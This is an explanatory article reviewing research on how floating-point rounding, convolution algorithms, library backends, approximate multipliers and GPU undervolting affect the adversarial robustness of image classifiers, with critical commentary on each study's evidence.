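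### What can be changed

Most of the arithmetic in an image classifier is convolution. A small filter, often 3 × 3 numbers, slides across the image or an earlier layer's output. At each position, the kernel multiplies the filter's numbers by the values beneath them and adds up the products. There are four main ways to compute this:

- Direct convolution follows the definition with nested loops.
- Matrix multiplication (GEMM) arranges the values under each filter position into one large matrix and multiplies it by the filters.
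- FFT convolution uses the fast Fourier transform to convert the image and the filter to frequencies, multiplies them there and converts the result back.
- Winograd convolution uses algebra to replace some of the multiplications with additions.

In exact arithmetic, all four algorithms give the same answer. Programmers rarely choose between them, because the framework usually does so by timing each one. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, found that TensorFlow timed each algorithm only once, just before a network's first run. They ran the same network on the same image in 33 separate sessions on one P100 GPU. The GPU used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

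A programmer can also switch TF32 on or off, or choose deterministic kernels, which add numbers in a fixed order. TensorFlow's deterministic option uses the first available algorithm instead of the fastest. This makes results repeatable on one machine, but another GPU may support different algorithms and give different results. Approximate multipliers require a different chip, or software that simulates one.

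### How Winograd convolution loses accuracy

Take a filter with three weights, g₀ to g₂, and four inputs, d₀ to d₃. The filter fits in two positions, so direct convolution needs six multiplications. Winograd convolution needs four, if the program computes the sums of weights in advance:

- m₁ = (d₀ − d₂) · g₀
- m₂ = (d₁ + d₂) · (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2
- m₃ = (d₂ − d₁) · (g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2
- m₄ = (d₁ − d₃) · g₂

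The two outputs are m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and m₂ − m₃ − m₄. The first expands to d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂, as it should.

The method is less accurate because it adds terms that later have to cancel. Suppose the weights are 1, 0 and 0, and the inputs are 1, 0, 4,096 and 0. The first output should be 1. But d₀ − d₂ is −4,095, which FP16 rounds to −4,096. Both m₂ and m₃ are 2,048, so the output is 0. Direct convolution gets the right answer because it multiplies 4,096 by a weight of zero.

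For images, the method computes a square tile of outputs at a time. Larger tiles need fewer multiplications per output but involve more cancellation. Barabasz, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Error Analysis and Improving the Accuracy of Winograd Convolution*, proved that the worst-case error bound grows exponentially with the size of the convolution. They also measured the error in FP32 for a 3 × 3 filter:

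| Output tile | Multiplications per output | Measured error | Relative to direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct convolution | 9 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 |
| 4 × 4 | 2.25 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 |
| 6 × 6 | 1.78 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 19 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.56 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 160 |
| 12 × 12 | 1.36 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,300 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.27 | 1.9 × 10⁻² | 420,000 |

There is little reason to use tiles larger than 6 × 6, because they save few more multiplications and quickly lose accuracy. Barabasz and colleagues had searched for the most accurate version at each size, so these errors are close to the lowest possible with this method. Using 64-bit precision for the additions before and after the multiplications reduced the error by a further 31–46%.

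With tiles of up to 6 × 6, the error stays below one part in a million. TF32 makes a much larger difference, since it can change each product by about 0.1%.

### The argument from scale

A single FP32 rounding changes a number by at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its value. The usual attack budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) is about half a million times larger. Rounding errors add up over a network's operations, but the total is still tiny compared with the change an attacker can cause.

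A rough calculation suggests that a new kernel would change very few predictions. Suppose it shifts the correct class's lead over the runner-up by at most 0.00001, and that after an attack, 30% of test images have leads spread evenly between −1 and 1. Then only about three images in a million have leads close enough to zero for the new kernel to change the prediction. Among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the expected number is 0.03.

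If TF32 shifts the lead by up to 0.01, it could change the classification of about 30 of the 10,000 images. Some would go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so robust accuracy would probably change by about 0.05 points or less.

Zhuang and colleagues found that differences in kernel rounding can grow during training until they affect the model about as much as a new random seed does. But the rounding errors of an ordinary kernel have no known tendency to push the weights towards robust solutions, so there is no reason to expect that changing the kernel will improve robustness on average.

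Kernel changes are also unlikely to help by adding random noise, because training already has far more noise than they add. The gradient from a batch of 128 images usually differs from the gradient over the whole training set by a large fraction of its own size, while the results of two FP32 kernels typically differ by a few millionths. If gradient noise made networks robust, the choice of images in each batch would already have done so.

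The argument does not cover kernels with bugs, or kernels whose errors are large or consistently biased in one direction. No study appears to have tested it directly by training the same network adversarially with different convolution algorithms and attacking the resulting networks with AutoAttack. Most of the available evidence concerns networks that were already trained.

### The same network on 75 platforms

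Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed, trained networks on 64 CPU configurations and 11 GPU configurations. The same network and image produced up to 26 different sets of output probabilities. On GPUs, each network gave between 8 and 10 different outputs. No two GPU configurations shared one, so the exact numbers were enough to identify the GPU.

On CPUs, the differences came mainly from how many numbers the processor handles at once, which changes the order of addition. They partly disappeared on machines with more cores, because each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions. On GPUs, the differences came mainly from the choice of convolution algorithm. For example, a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070 gave the same results until the last three convolutions, where one switched to Winograd and the other continued with matrix multiplication.

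Despite this variety, the predicted class rarely changed on natural images, and the differences did not show up in ordinary test accuracy. Schlögl and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy, but if it is one percentage point higher on one platform than on another with the same weights and perturbed images, rounding is unlikely to be the cause.

### Unordered addition on a GPU

In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) studied kernels that add numbers in whatever order the GPU's threads finish. In a simple linear classifier, changing the order of addition could flip the prediction only for points within a few billionths of the boundary between classes.

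They then trained 100 ten-layer graph neural networks on the Cora citation dataset and classified 500 papers with each. The table gives the average number of papers classified correctly. The targeted attack uses gradients to search for examples close to the decision boundary.

| Attack and size | Fixed order | Unordered | Order biased by an attacker | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
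| PGD, 0.001 | 348 | 348 | 348 | 348 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 301 | 301 | 292 | 287 |
| Targeted, 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

To bias the order, the attacker runs large matrix multiplications on the same GPU, choosing their size by trial and error. Shanmugavelu and colleagues counted the attack as successful only if it caused a misclassification in at least 75% of 1,000 runs. The last column comes from a gradient-based search over all possible orders, including ones that a real GPU might never use.

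Unordered addition flipped some predictions from run to run, but the averages in the first two columns are the same. Deterministic kernels stop an attacker from exploiting the order of addition, which is useful on a shared GPU, but they do not make the network more robust to ordinary attacks.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues report a largest drop of 4.6%, for the targeted attack at 0.01. The table shows a smaller drop for that case, from 316 papers to 303, which is 2.6 percentage points or 4.1% of the original number.

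All 100 networks in the experiment were also trained from the same starting weights with fixed seeds, yet the number of papers they classified correctly had a standard deviation of about 9, or 1.8 percentage points. If the seeds controlled every other source of randomness, the order of addition during training caused all of that variation. Comparing one network trained with each kernel could then easily show a gain of two percentage points even if the kernel made no real difference.

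### Images that get different labels from different libraries

Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, searched for "Chimera examples", images whose predicted label depends on which library does the arithmetic. They tested six libraries that PyTorch and TensorFlow can use as backends: OpenBLAS, Eigen, BLIS, Intel MKL, Apple Accelerate and NVIDIA's cuBLAS.

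The search for a pair of libraries works like a tug-of-war:

1. An ordinary attack moves a test image close to the boundary between two classes.
2. The program rounds the image to valid 8-bit pixel values.
3. It computes a gradient with each library, aiming for the original class in one and a different class in the other.
4. It averages the two gradients, moves the image and repeats, up to 3,000 times, until the libraries disagree.

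The search succeeded for every pair of libraries, with a success rate of 16–24% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 9–18% for pairs of CPU libraries and 95–96% for pairs that included cuBLAS. On ImageNet, it was 27–44% for pairs of CPU libraries and 100% for pairs that included cuBLAS.

Möller and colleagues attribute the high GPU rates to convolution. The CPU versions appear to share PyTorch's default convolution code and differ only in their fully connected layers, whereas the GPU has its own convolution kernels. TF32 may also be responsible. The GPU was an RTX 3090, on which PyTorch uses TF32 for convolutions unless the user switches it off. This explanation would fit the result on Fashion-MNIST, where the network had no convolutions and cuBLAS did not stand out. However, Möller and colleagues report using a 23-bit fraction in all experiments, so they may have switched TF32 off.

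The regions of disagreement are small. Between CPU libraries, they rarely extended more than 100 FP32 steps (0.000006 for a pixel value between 0.5 and 1) from the Chimera example. Between the GPU and a CPU, they reached up to 100,000 steps, or about one and a half grey levels. The region takes up less of the attacker's budget than one and a half grey levels would, because Möller and colleagues measured it with random changes, whose effects mostly cancel out. If the network is roughly linear there, the region is about 55 times thinner (√3,072) in the direction an attacker would choose.

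Ordinary adversarial examples are almost never classified differently on different backends. When Möller and colleagues used the CW attack, which stops as close to the decision boundary as it can, 1.76% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images were classified differently on the GPU and CPU, while the CPU libraries always gave the same results as each other. A perturbation that fools a network on one backend should therefore nearly always fool it on another.

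Adversarial training reduced the success of the Chimera search by 30–40%, but more steps in the initial attack restored some of that success. Adding tiny noise to each image worked better. The noise, determined by the image and a secret key, reduced the success rate to between 0% and 0.69% without lowering accuracy. It hides the narrow regions where libraries disagree, but doesn't defend against ordinary attacks, which can change each pixel by much more.

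### Checking a gain that appears on one backend

If a network is more robust on one backend, the simplest check is to save the perturbed images and classify them with the same weights on a second backend, with TF32 off in both. Hardly any predictions should differ, given the argument from scale. If dozens do, the two backends are probably computing different functions.

*Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) compared CPU outputs with those from a GPU and from compiled code in 672 checks, and 72% agreed within the chosen tolerance. Of the 168 checks at each tolerance, 48 failed at each of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and 44 still failed at 10⁻³. If ordinary FP32 rounding had caused most of the failures, many more checks should have passed as the tolerance was relaxed a thousandfold. The results therefore don't support Li's conclusion that most failures came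 from fine numerical differences.

Li's breakdown of the failures points to other causes, such as operations that a backend only partly supported. In object detection, the backends also listed candidate objects in different orders, which changed the final selection. Sorting the candidates by a fixed rule solved that problem.

Another check is to vary the rounding on purpose. In *Fuzzy PyTorch*, Gonzalez Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues present a tool that randomly rounds results up or down while a network runs. They tried it on networks with up to 341 million weights and found it 5 to 60 times faster than Verrou, an existing tool. If a gain in robustness disappears under random rounding, it depended on the exact arithmetic, not on the weights.

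### A multiplier that makes large errors

Approximate multipliers save energy by using simpler circuits that often give slightly wrong answers. In *Defensive Approximation*, Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020) proposed using one as a defence. They kept ordinary trained weights, without retraining, and replaced the multiplier in the convolution layers at inference.

The circuit changes how the fraction parts of two FP32 numbers are multiplied. A normal multiplier uses many full adders, each of which adds three bits, A, B and C, and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. The approximate adder ignores C and outputs B as the sum and A as the carry. Both output bits are correct for only four of the eight possible inputs. In 96% of test multiplications, the result was too large in absolute value, and larger numbers generally had larger errors.

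Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, falling from 97.93% to 97.67% on MNIST and from 81% to 80% on CIFAR-10. Guesmi and colleagues then made adversarial images on the exact network and tested them on the approximate one. Every image fooled the exact network. The table shows how many also fooled the approximate version:

| Attack | LeNet-5, MNIST | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 38% |
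| PGD | 28% | 31% |
| CW | 1% | 17% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 35% |
| Boundary | 17% | 37% |

These are transfer attacks by an attacker who does not know about the multiplier. CW, DeepFool and the Boundary attack also stop just across the decision boundary, where a small change in the arithmetic can undo them, as in Pizarro and colleagues' tests on speech. An attacker can respond by pushing the image further across. *DNNShield* (2022) tested several approximation-based defences against CW perturbations with different safety margins. Most worked fairly well at low and medium margins, but defences with a fixed error rate failed at high ones.

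Attacking the approximate network directly would be a better test, but simulating the circuit was so slow that one adversarial image took five to six days. Guesmi and colleagues therefore ran only CW and DeepFool, on a limited number of MNIST digits. Both attacks needed larger perturbations to fool the approximate network, by an average Euclidean norm of 1.23 for CW and 5.12 for DeepFool.

That may be real robustness, or the attacks may have worked badly. The multiplier's errors jump unpredictably as its inputs change, so the gradient is a poor predictor of what a small step will do. The network also became much more confident, with 74.5% of digits above 0.8 confidence using the approximate multiplier, compared with fewer than 20% using the exact one. Guesmi and colleagues attribute the robustness to this confidence, but multiplying the logits by a constant greater than 1 would raise confidence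 too and leave every prediction unchanged. Defensive distillation also produced high confidence without making networks harder to fool.

They also tried BF16, which a framework user can select without special hardware. It did not improve robustness to FGSM, PGD or CW.

### Other multipliers, other results

Siddique and Hoque (2021) tested a range of 8-bit approximate multipliers in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?* and concluded that approximation is not a universal defence. Like Guesmi and colleagues, they replaced the multiplier only in trained networks and generated the perturbations on the versions with exact multipliers. They used ten attacks, including FGSM-style methods, PGD, random noise and contrast reduction.

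The approximate networks often did worse than the exact one. Under PGD with a budget of 0.05 on MNIST, accuracy fell from 98% to 97% with the exact multiplier and from 93% to 70% with one of the approximate ones. The gap was largest under contrast reduction. At a budget of 1.5 in the Euclidean norm, the exact network lost 0.06% of its accuracy and an approximate network lost 53%. Since this crude change hardly affected the exact network, the weakness in this case came from the approximate multiplier.

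In general, networks using multipliers with larger errors were less accurate on unaltered images and lost more accuracy under attack. There were exceptions, including a multiplier that improved accuracy under PGD but made the network far more vulnerable to contrast reduction. On CIFAR-10, gradient attacks had almost the same effect with exact and approximate multipliers. These results don't support a general rule that arithmetic errors protect a network, even against an attacker who doesn't know about them.

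*Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2024) tests six further configurations on a LeNet-5, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, again without retraining. It reports gains of up to 10 points in robust accuracy under FGSM, BIM and PGD, but also losses of about the same size. One multiplier that keeps only three of eight bits lowered the ResNet-50's robust accuracy by up to 30 points.

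The test sets seem to have been very small. All the reported changes for LeNet-5 are multiples of 1.5625%, which is one image in 64. The changes for the two CIFAR-10 networks are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 images. If the exact and approximate networks differ on 10 of 50 images, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points. Picking the best result from many combinations of multiplier, attack and budget would then produce a gain of 10 points by chance. The 30-point loss is too large to attribute to chance, and that multiplier also lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images by 7 points.

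### Training on an undervolted GPU

In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) introduced the errors during training instead of in the finished network. They lowered the voltage of an RTX 3090 from 1.031 V to between 0.806 and 0.837 V and kept its clock speed the same. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a signal may not arrive before the next clock tick, and the chip can then read a wrong bit.

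Omidi and colleagues multiplied two arrays a billion times to see these faults. Nearly all the wrong bits were in the fraction part of the numbers, where they do little harm. A trained network's accuracy barely changed at the lower voltage.

They trained a LeNet, a small VGG and a MobileNetV3 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both standard and adversarial training. They trained each network at both normal and low voltage, using the same seeds and starting weights. They then attacked every network at normal voltage, using 100-step PGD with a range of perturbation budgets. This was sensible, because any faults at low voltage would have disturbed the attack's gradients.

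The low-voltage version was more robust for every network, dataset and type of training. The gap widened at larger attack budgets and was smallest for MobileNetV3. Omidi and colleagues show the gains in graphs but don't give numbers for them.

There is reason to take the result seriously. Three architectures and two types of training gave at least six comparisons. If the voltage had no effect, each comparison would be equally likely to go either way, and all six would favour low voltage only one time in 64. The results at different budgets add little evidence, since they come from the same pairs of networks.

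The mechanism proposed by Omidi and colleagues is less convincing. They suggest the faults act as noise that steers training towards flatter, more stable solutions, but they describe the errors as small, random and unbiased, and the ordinary noise from choosing batches of images is far larger. Rare faults in the exponent could matter more, because a single wrong bit there changes a number by at least a factor of two. The experiments do not separate the effects of these rare faults from those of the small errors.

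Omidi and colleagues used only PGD, without AutoAttack or a black-box attack, so they cannot rule out gradient masking. They also do not report how much results vary between repeated runs, and matching the seeds does not remove that variation.

The energy saving is easier to believe because the reported 34–39% reduction in power is about what theory predicts. Most of a chip's power use scales with the square of the voltage. However, the lowest stable voltage may differ between two cards of the same model, so another user would have to find it by trial and error.

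A repeat of the study would need several seeds at each voltage and AutoAttack on every network. It should also include networks trained at normal voltage with software-generated errors of the same size and frequency. If those networks became as robust as the ones trained at reduced voltage, the faults would be the cause, and anyone could reproduce the effect without undervolting a GPU.
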